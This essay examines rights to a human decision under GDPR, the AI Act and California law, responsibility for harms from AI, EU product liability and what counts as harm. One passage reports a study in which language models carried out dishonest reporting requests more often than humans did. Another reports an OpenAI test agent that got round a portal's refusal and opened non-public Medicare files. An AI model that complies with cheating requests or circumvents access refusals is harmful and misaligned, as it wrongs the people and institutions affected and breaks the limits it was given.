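Article 22 covers only decisions that a machine makes alone. If one company calculates a score and another uses it to refuse a loan, each can deny having made an automated decision. The Court of Justice closed much of this loophole on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA.

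SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. The company gave her the score and a general outline of its method, withheld the rest as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

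The Court found three conditions in Article 22 and took them in turn.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's program used personal data to estimate the probability that someone would repay, which is a form of profiling, and Article 22 expressly includes profiling.
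3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore had a significant effect, even though another company sent the refusal.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. If OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, SCHUFA could answer that it had decided nothing. The lender would usually not know how the score was produced, so OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA then needed its own exception, and the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to determine whether German law on scoring validly provided one.

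The test's weak point is the vague word "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 80% of cases would be. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it debatable how far Article 22 applies to decisions that are largely, but not solely, automated. SCHUFA settles that question only for the most heavily automated cases. The test also makes a scoring company's legal duties depend on its customers' behavior, which the company may not know about.

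The roofer's case is a little different because his bank runs the program itself, but the Court's reasoning still applies. If the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores under 50, the loan officer's signature should not protect it. But the roofer would have to prove that pattern, and the bank has the figures he would need. The judgment probably doesn't apply to the software firm, since the firm sells the program and never scores him.

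### Contesting a decision

Britain has moved furthest towards relying on appeals. In February 2026 the automated-decision rules of its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without fitting them into one of the three exceptions, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. If a significant decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", the organisation must tell the person about it, let him respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

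To appeal, the roofer needs to know what to challenge in the decision. One common type of explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed it, such as £4,000 more in annual income. This helps someone who plans to apply again. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting is different because it means changing a decision that somebody has already made. If the program misread the roofer's income, advice on earning more doesn't help him contest the decision.

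*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) proposes letting a rejected applicant see the values the program used for him, run a limited number of alternative inputs through it, add information it lacked, and learn whether equally accurate models disagree about him. If the bank could have bought any of five programs with the same overall accuracy, and three of them would have approved him, the refusal depended as much on the bank's choice of program as on his finances. Current law gives him much less. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, subject to a case-by-case weighing of trade secrets.

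The EU's AI Act will add a right to an explanation that applies even when a human took part in the decision. Under Article 86, people can ask what role a high-risk system played in a significant decision about them, and what the main elements of that decision were, but they can't demand a new decision. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. According to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), lawmakers postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 was not postponed, but the high-risk classification it depends on was, so the roofer probably can't use it before December 2027.

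Workers for delivery and ride-hailing apps have a stronger claim. The EU's Platform Work Directive provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take *or support* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*). Because it includes decisions that a system only supports, there is no argument about what "solely" means. A platform must reply in writing within two weeks of a request for review. Member states must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

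Published counts of how often people use these rights are hard to find, but appeals in American health insurance give a rough idea. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that private insurers in Medicare turned down about 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Both people and software make such refusals, and those who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't. But about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged, and it would be surprising if nearly all of them were right.

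People do better when they organise. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, and that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The Digital Omnibus could make such cases harder to bring. EDRi reads the first Council draft as allowing an organisation to refuse an access request if it shows that the person had an "abusive intention". A company facing a lawsuit may be quick to allege such an intention.

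### Opting out in advance

Opting out is the rarest legal form of the right to a human decision. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) said that people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate", but it had no legal force. The GDPR's consent exception has a similar effect, since an automated decision that relies on a person's consent can't be made without it.

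California's privacy regulations come closest to a general opt-out. From January 2027, covered businesses must let consumers refuse automated systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making on matters such as housing, jobs and healthcare. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Many will presumably prefer that, because they then pay for a human only when someone appeals. The rules would seldom help the roofer, since California exempts personal data that federal financial-privacy law already covers.

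If applicants can opt out of the program, those who expect a low score are the most likely to do so. Some of them, like the roofer, have a good explanation, but others are bad risks. If there are many bad risks, the loan officer will learn to distrust anyone who asks for her, and applicants with good explanations will be better off staying with the program. Appeals are less prone to this problem because the applicant brings a specific complaint about a specific decision.

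Speed matters too. If the program decides in seconds and the officer takes three weeks, a roofer who needs a van on Monday has little choice but to use the program.

### Closing a class of decisions to machines

France's 1978 rule for courts is the oldest exclusion of machines, and a version of it is still in force. In *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, Farooqui (2026) argues that a fair trial should include a similar guarantee. Outside the courts, lawmakers have mostly excluded machines based on occupation or how serious the outcome is.

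Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to rate each system from level I to level IV by its likely impact on people's rights, health and economic interests, and by how reversible that impact is. At levels I and II the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. This fits the reasons for wanting a human decision better than one rule for all systems would, but departments rate their own systems. The directive is also an instruction to officials, so an affected person can't enforce it as directly as a statutory right.

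Under the Platform Work Directive, only a human may suspend a worker's account or end the working relationship. California has taken a similar approach to ordinary employment. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill of the same name, SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027.

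Employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that if they rely on one "primarily", someone must corroborate its output with the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the output can't be corroborated, or proves inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employee gets a written notice and may ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. The act doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors, all of which the vetoed bill covered.

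Many oversight laws require a human reviewer without saying what the reviewer must do. SB 947 requires the reviewer to find evidence other than the machine's conclusion. The act should stop dismissals where the employer has no evidence but a score, but it will not stop every bad dismissal, because a manager who already wants to dismiss someone can probably find something in the personnel file.

A separate California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The AI Act's milder Article 14 requires producers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. But it doesn't give anyone the right to a human decision, and its start date has moved to December 2027 with the other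 high-risk rules.

| Law | When it applies | What the affected person gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decision based solely on automated processing | No such decision without an exception; under contract or consent, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since 2018; amendment pending |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
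| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a high-risk system's output | An explanation | Probably usable from December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that a machine takes or supports | Human review; only a human may suspend or dismiss | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Automation replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human | Compliance due from January 2027 |
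| California SB 947 | Employer relies primarily on a machine to discipline or dismiss | Human corroboration and written notice | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Federal decision with high or very high impact | A human makes the final decision | In force since 2019 |

A narrower exclusion treats refusals and approvals differently. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that a system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". At the bank, this could mean that the program may approve applications but only the officer may refuse them. Few applicants would object to being approved by a machine.

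It would also save work. Suppose the program can approve 700 of 1,000 applications, and an officer needs 20 minutes to read a file. Reading every file would take her about 333 hours, and reading only the 300 possible refusals would take 100. If she read only the files of refused applicants who appealed, and one in five did, she would need 20 hours. The rule works less well where money is limited. An aid agency that automatically approves the top of its queue may have no money left when a human reaches the bottom, so the machine will in effect have rejected the people there.

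### Would a better machine be a better right?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most developed case against all three forms. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) concentrates on decisions by the state and examines four possible justifications for the right: human decisions might be more accurate across the population, they might respect people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, they might be better reasoned and more closely fitted to the individual, or machine decisions might have bad effects on third parties. Huq finds that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. Like machines, officials generalise from past cases, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. He would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that also takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

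In statistics, a program is calibrated if the outcomes it predicts happen as often as its probabilities imply. If it is calibrated, about 60% of the applicants to whom it gives a 60% chance of repaying will repay. Calibration is worth demanding, but a program can be calibrated overall and still misjudge particular groups. Suppose it gives 400 applicants a 60% chance, and 240 of them repay. If 100 of the 400 are self-employed and 80 of those repay, the program has badly underrated the self-employed and overrated the other 300, of whom only 160 repay. A right to calibration therefore has to specify the groups for which it holds.

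The roofer also couldn't test the program's calibration, because that takes hundreds of decisions and he has only his own. A regulator with access to the bank's records could find that the program underrates the self-employed and make the bank fix it for everyone, which no single appeal would do. But a perfectly calibrated program may still have the wrong figure for his income. Human review seems to me the better way to correct that kind of error, and Huq's right the better remedy for a bad program, so there is little reason to make people choose between them.

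Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that lawmakers insist more firmly on a human as the stakes rise, even in fields such as healthcare and transport where she sees strong evidence for automation. This is a fair criticism of laws that require a human in every decision, since that person may discard the machine's good answers, as clinicians did in the French kidney trial. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may eventually call for governments to decide by machine.

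The criticism has less force against a right to contest. A reviewer who checks everything has to find rare errors without help, but an applicant who appeals knows about his contract with the builder and can tell the officer where to look. The cases that reach her should also contain a higher share of errors than the bank's files as a whole, so her review is more likely to help. The applicant also gets a hearing, which many people value even when they lose. He can add facts that the program lacked, but a language model could now read the builder's letter too, so part of the case for a human is a case for letting people add information.

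However, when only refused applicants can appeal, more people who would default get loans. Suppose the program and the officer each wrongly approve 10% of such applicants, and their mistakes are independent. If all those the program refuses appeal to the officer, 19% get loans instead of 10%. The bank will pass on the cost of the extra defaults, and of the officer's time, to other borrowers.

Appeals can also create an inequality that the program didn't. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 50 with an accountant and 50 without. If 40% of those with an accountant appeal but only 10% of those without do, and the officer corrects 60% of the mistakes she sees, she corrects 12 refusals for people with accountants and 3 for people without. The bank could reduce the gap by putting a one-click appeal in the refusal letter, or by sending every refusal to the officer. Sending her every refusal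 would take five times as long in the example above, and would bring back the problem of the reviewer who has to find the errors herself.

Human prejudice can enter at the same point, as it may have done with the weaker judges in the American bail study. An applicant whom a prejudiced officer would refuse may be safer with the program, and excluding machines takes that choice away from him. This loss is harder to justify for a van loan than for a prison sentence, where the argument from dignity may justify it.

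Finally, it is getting harder to tell which decisions are human, and *The right to human decision* warns that hybrids of people and AI will make it harder still. An officer who pastes the roofer's complaint into a chatbot and signs the reply has arguably given him a human review. Her involvement may even leave him worse off, because he now has to understand both the program's score and how she interpreted it, a difficulty that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes.

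California's privacy regulations have the most useful definition of human involvement. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The roofer can't tell from a signed letter whether the officer met any of these conditions. A short note of the documents she read and what she concluded from them would give him something to contest.

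## Who is responsible for what the machine decides?

The loan officer's signature on a refusal letter gives the roofer someone to complain to, but it doesn't show that the officer is to blame. Several of the rule texts assume that someone is always to blame. Under Pal's third law, for example, humans remain "fully responsible" for what follows from using AI. It is less clear which humans are responsible, and for exactly what.

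### Control and knowledge

People usually escape blame for a harm if they could not control what happened or could not have known about it. Hedlund and Persson base developers' duties on these two conditions. They hold that a person acting under coercion is normally not responsible, and that knowledge includes foreseeing what will follow if she acts, acts differently or does nothing. They also consider people blameworthy for bad actions that result from ignorance of moral norms. Someone who causes harm unintentionally, without having done anything objectionable, is not morally responsible for it.

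Suppose the bank's program has learned from old loans to count irregular deposits against applicants. No engineer wrote that rule or knew about it. The bank's directors saw only the program's overall accuracy, and the loan officer saw only a score of 41. All of them contributed to the roofer being refused a loan, but it is hard to find one who both knew about the rule and could have changed it.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that using learning machines unavoidably leads to cases where a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Such a machine may behave in ways its manufacturer and operator cannot predict, even in principle, so in his view nobody can fairly hold them morally responsible or liable. Society could either accept this responsibility gap or stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic.

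His premise still holds, because nobody can predict exactly what a large language model will write. But people are often responsible for things they could not predict exactly. The owner of a bad-tempered dog doesn't know whom it will bite, or when, but she is responsible if it bites someone because she knew it might and could have kept it on a lead.

Hedlund and Persson report a similar reply from the philosopher Sven Nyholm and, later, from Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler. Nyholm compared a developer's relation to an AI system with a parent's supervision of a small child. Himmelreich and Köhler argue that developers supervise a system because they "maintain, improve, and teach" it. On this view, a developer can be responsible for harm the system causes because she trained it, even if she could not control each step, and blame falls on the people who can influence the system's behaviour.

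The reply weakens the control condition, but the knowledge condition still requires that a developer foresaw, or could have foreseen, the *kind* of harm that occurred. Lenders have long known that self-employed people have irregular incomes, so the software firm has no excuse if it didn't test for that problem. If a program fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, supervising it doesn't make anyone blameworthy, just as parents are to blame for careless supervision but not for everything a child does. Supervision also weakens after a sale, because the firm may never see the roofer's file and the bank, which sees every outcome, cannot retrain the program.

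So some of Matthias's gap remains, but it is a gap in blame. An injured person may care more about getting an explanation, a repair or money, and none of these requires anyone to be guilty. Employers commonly have to pay for their employees' mistakes even when they made none themselves. Matthias went too far by including liability in the gap, since the law can make a company pay for harm it could not have predicted.

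### The person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure sometimes falls on a human operator who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and its designers' reputations at the operator's expense. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island accident, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

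In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin examines a fatal collision in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving Uber car failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and hit her while the safety driver was streaming a television programme instead of watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that Uber had given its driver a job that people do badly, because they predictably lose attention when they passively monitor a mostly reliable system.

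That doesn't clear the driver, who could have left the programme off. The driver and Uber can both be at fault, because blaming one doesn't excuse the other. The problem is that public discussion, by Htin's account, focused much more on the driver's distraction than on the design.

If a social worker overrides a predictive program and a child is hurt, people blame her for ignoring the data. If she follows the program and it discriminates, people blame her for that too. Because she can expect blame either way, she has no reason to look harder at the case file.

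### A doctor follows a wrong recommendation

In *Three Inverse Laws of AI*, Pal wants any bad consequence of acting on a machine's output to fall "entirely on the human decision-maker" where nothing physically prevents that person from reviewing the output first. The AI's recommendation is no defence, because a person decided to follow it.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses a program that recommends doses of an antibiotic. The drug builds up in people with weak kidneys and can damage their hearing. The producer trained the program on few such patients, so the doses it recommends for them are too high. A doctor follows one of these recommendations, and her patient loses his hearing.

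If the patient's kidney results were on the doctor's screen and she had time to read them, much of the blame is hers, because she could have prevented the harm and any doctor prescribing this drug should know to check. But if the hospital put the results four menus away and gave her two minutes per patient, it made the mistake likely. Or suppose the results were normal because the patient's kidneys failed later that day, and the producer's tests had shown that the program ignored warning signs in such patients. If the producer told nobody, the doctor had no reason to doubt the dose.

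Under Pal's rule, the doctor is entirely responsible in all three versions, because she could have reviewed the recommendation before she acted. That is plausible in the first version and unfair in the third. The word "entirely" is harder to defend given Pal's own post, where Pal criticises search engines for putting AI answers at the top of the page and vendors for making their warnings too easy to miss. A producer whose design encourages people to trust an output is partly responsible when they do.

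One could read "the human decision-maker" as the hospital, which decided to rely on the program. Pal writes that responsibility rests with "the people who decide to rely on it", and includes organisations among those who deploy AI. This reading is fairer to the doctor, but it still doesn't hold the producer responsible.

Pal's rule does have an advantage. The loan officer hesitated to override the program partly because she expected more blame for a wrong override than for following a wrong score, and the rule would narrow that difference. If an institution accepts "The AI told us so" as an excuse, people will use it often. But removing the excuse requires only that the operator bear *some* of the consequences.

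### Putting prices on precautions

American courts have a formula that helps to divide responsibility more carefully. Under the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the loss of hearing amounts to £150,000. The producer, the hospital and the doctor were then all negligent, because each could have taken a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The producer could have spent £300,000 testing its program on more kidney patients, which would have prevented four such injuries across all its hospitals, worth £600,000. The hospital could have spent £20,000 moving the kidney results onto the main screen, with an even chance of preventing one injury, worth £75,000. The doctor could have taken two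 minutes, at a cost of £4, to look up the results. If that check prevents an injury in one patient out of 10,000, it is worth £15.

How careful the doctor must be depends on how well the producer has done its job. If the producer had done its testing and cut the doctor's risk to one in 100,000, her check would be worth only £1.50, and skipping it would be reasonable by this formula. But she usually can't see how well the producer has done its job. The producer and the hospital have the error figures, and if they withhold them, they take away knowledge she needs to be fully responsible.

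Some results are impossible for any doctor to check. Htin gives the example of a program that finds tumours from patterns of pixels invisible to the human eye. The doctor may be unable to verify the result however much time she has, so *B* is effectively infinite for her.

This shows that Pal's exception is too narrow. It covers only machines that act faster than a person can intervene, such as self-driving cars. Pal accepts that telling a driver to stay vigilant doesn't solve that problem, and makes the system's designers responsible for investigating failures and adding safeguards. The same reasoning should apply when people can't check an output because they lack the senses or information to do so. The exception is also incomplete for the machines it covers, because investigating a crash and fixing the software helps protect pedestrians in the future, but Pal doesn't specify who compensates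 someone who has already been injured.

Htin proposes separate duties for deployers and developers. The deployer would have to design the work around what people can do, and train operators on how the system works and how it fails. The developer would have to show that its system is robust. If the system caused a harm nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Both deployer and developer would have to monitor the system after its release and report failures.

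Moving the burden of proof to the developer makes sense, because a developer can usually prevent an error more easily than thousands of doctors can catch it. The weak part of the rule is that developers can defend themselves by showing they followed a risk-management standard. A company can complete every step of such a standard and still sell a program that gives kidney patients too much of a drug. Risk assessments should count for less than a test of the program on the patients who were at risk.

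### Asking a machine to cheat

The doctor receives advice from a machine, but people also give machines orders, and they may do so partly to avoid doing something wrong themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

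When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

| How people gave instructions | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| No machine: they reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number the die could show | About 75% |
| They chose the example data from which the machine learned | About 50% |
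| They set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to lie, for example by reporting a six when the die shows a two, but someone who sets the goal to profit doesn't have to. The researchers explain the effect by arguing that vague instructions let people profit from dishonesty without asking for it outright. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since people could take a "profit" setting as a sign that the experimenters don't mind cheating.

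In further experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models complied more often. Human agents carried out fully dishonest requests in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, while the models did so in roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the model and the task. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it, and general reminders to be ethical did less. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current models. The findings about people are less likely to become outdated.

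The experiments also weaken the excuse that someone who only set the machine's goal isn't responsible for how the machine pursued it. A participant who chose profit over accuracy controlled the goal and could easily foresee what the machine would do, so there is no responsibility gap. If the bank's directors tell the software firm to cut losses by any means, they are still responsible for how the program treats the self-employed, even if nobody mentioned that group. The experiments also suggest a reason to keep human intermediaries, since a clerk may refuse an order that a machine would carry out.

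### Hours without review

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching websites and running other software. Suppose the loan officer asks one to research the roofer's business, then goes home. If it acts every ten seconds for eight hours, it will take 2,880 actions. Spending 30 seconds checking each one would take her 24 hours, or three working days.

Pal's exception doesn't clearly cover this. Each action is fast, but the agent could wait for approval before every one, so review is physically possible. The rule would then make the officer answer for 2,880 actions that nobody expected her to read. Holding her responsible for the task she set, and for ignoring any obvious danger in it, is more reasonable. The bank is responsible for the accounts and systems it let the agent use, and the producer is responsible for how the agent behaves when a website refuses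 its request. The supervision argument fits agents well if somebody is actually supervising them.

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research Australian spending on medicines. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused it some information, and nobody stopped the agent before it opened the files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

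The direct harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But Services Australia, which runs the portal, had to investigate and repair an old system, and millions of Medicare members, none of whom had chosen to use the agent, had to trust that their records were safe.

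OpenAI was the producer, deployer and operator, so it had no other company to blame. It said that its models had taken actions "we did not intend". That may well be true, and it is the situation Matthias described. But the company had chosen the task, the safeguards and the connection to the internet. An agent looking for a way round a refusal is a foreseeable kind of problem, even if nobody could have predicted which website would be involved.

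Responsibility for the delay is easier to settle. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. For those four weeks, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have phoned the agency. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. The government also lost time. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

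### Who answered for it

Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he called the company's response insufficient. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this had enabled the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

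No one has faced a penalty. Australian law forbids computer intrusion, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had started no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reports and the source for this account, also reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences.

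On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to require AI developers to build in security throughout development, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A new regulator could impose large fines.

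The recommendation on reporting is more tentative than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes it as asking the government to "consider" making reporting mandatory, and notes that the review's findings have not been published. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had apologised and changed its monitoring, but the new duties were still proposals.

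One proposal that bears directly on Matthias's problem is for officials to consider a crime of failing to prevent certain harms by AI. Prosecutors would have to show only that the company had failed to take the required precautions, not that anyone there wanted the agent to open the files. This would make the supervision argument part of criminal law. It could be fair if the law states the precautions in advance. Otherwise, a court would be tempted to treat every incident as proof that the company had done too little.

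### Paying without blame

In the EU, an injured person will soon have an easier way to get compensation from a producer. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. Lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own counted as a product under the old directive, which dates from 1985. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

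Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient who lost his hearing would not have to prove that the software firm was careless. He would still have to prove that the program was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. This is hard to do with a program he has never seen, so the directive helps him. Once he has a plausible claim, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows they are likely. The firm can try to rebut this presumption. Htin leaves out the requirement to show likelihood, which makes the presumption sound more generous than it is.

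The directive also limits the moral crumple zone. If a defective product and a doctor's mistake both contribute to a patient's injury, the mistake doesn't reduce what the producer owes the patient. The producer may then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law. Producers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates they control, or from their failure to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

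One defence could reopen Matthias's gap. A producer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, a firm that never tested its program on kidney patients can't plead its own ignorance. The defence might succeed if the program failed in a way that no known test could reveal.

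A claim against the hospital or the doctor would normally still depend on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. The revised directive compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A refused loan is a purely financial loss, so the roofer could prove that the program misread his income and still get nothing under the directive.

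## What does it mean not to harm users?

Unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, the no-harm rule doesn't list the damage it covers, so its meaning depends on what counts as harm. Clarke included injuries, lost money, damaged reputations, and the self-respect that workers may lose when machines replace them. Hedlund and Persson cite Schurr and colleagues, who define harm as a "significant" loss in utility, whether physical or mental. This definition is clearer, but it misses some wrongs that matter and leaves open what the loss is measured against.

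### Kinds of harm

The most obvious harm comes from a wrong decision. A benefits office may refuse a payment to someone entitled to it, or the bank may refuse the roofer a loan he would have repaid. Wrong approvals can hurt too, since a borrower who can't keep up the payments may lose the van and damage his credit record.

A procedure can wrong someone even when the outcome is right. Suppose an office has overpaid a woman by £300 and sends her a letter demanding it back without giving reasons. She does owe the money, so if harm means lost utility, the letter has barely harmed her. But she can't check the figure, and if the letter had demanded £3,000, she couldn't have shown why that was wrong. The office owes her notice, reasons and a chance to answer, whether or not they would change the result.

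Manipulation is harder to spot because the victim may be pleased. Suppose the bank's program learns that the roofer accepts almost any offer late at night, and offers him an expensive loan at 11 p.m. The bank has assessed him correctly and completed its paperwork, but it got his agreement by exploiting his tiredness. In Asimov's story "Liar!", which Hedlund and Persson discuss, a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear to avoid hurting them, but its lies hurt them more than the truth would have.

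Decisions also affect people who never used the system. If the roofer can't buy the van, his apprentice may lose her job. Balkin calls the harms that businesses impose on the public through their algorithms "algorithmic nuisance". Taken literally, the no-harm rule doesn't protect the apprentice, because the program made no decision about her. Extending the rule to everyone would protect her, but it would also cover almost any decision, because if one roofer gets a van, another may lose work.

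People can also accept a risk knowingly. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017), the philosopher Tom Sorell discusses robots that help elderly people live independently. An elderly woman may reasonably prefer a steep walk, where she might fall, to constant monitoring. A robot that let her go would break Asimov's first law, but Sorell thinks everyone should respect a competent adult's choice to risk only a minor injury. This argument does little to excuse a benefits office whose program harms claimants by mistake, because they apply out of need and don't choose the program's error rate.

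### Worse off than what?

Suppose that out of 100 applicants who would repay a loan, a bank's officers used to refuse 12. The bank now uses a program that refuses 8, and the best program on the market would refuse 5. Whether the bank's program does harm depends on whether we compare it with the officers or with the best program.

Suppose a bank uses a machine to decide on 100 loan applications. Compared with making no decision, the bank harms none of the applicants, because without a decision none of them would have a loan. This baseline is too lenient on the bank. At a benefits office, the same baseline is too strict. Payments continue until someone stops them, so even stopping a fraudster's payments would count as harming him.

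The program refuses four fewer good applicants than the officers did, but it may refuse different people. If only three applicants are refused by both, the program accepts nine whom the officers would have refused and refuses five whom they would have accepted. Those five are worse off because the bank bought the program. If the roofer is one of them, he gains nothing from the nine other approvals.

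Compared with the best available system, the program refuses three people too many. This standard is demanding because the best system may cost more than a small bank can afford, and a better one may appear next year.

Another baseline is what the claimant is entitled to under benefits law. Refusing an honest claimant deprives him of something he had a right to, even if the old clerks would have made the same mistake, whereas stopping a fraudster's payments does not. Entitlement seems the best test of whether a claimant has suffered a wrong outcome, while comparisons with the clerks and with rival systems help to decide whether the office should use this system. The roofer has no general right to a loan, so the comparisons have to be the main test in his case.

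### Why the rule cannot mean zero harm

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its program catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged claims are honest.

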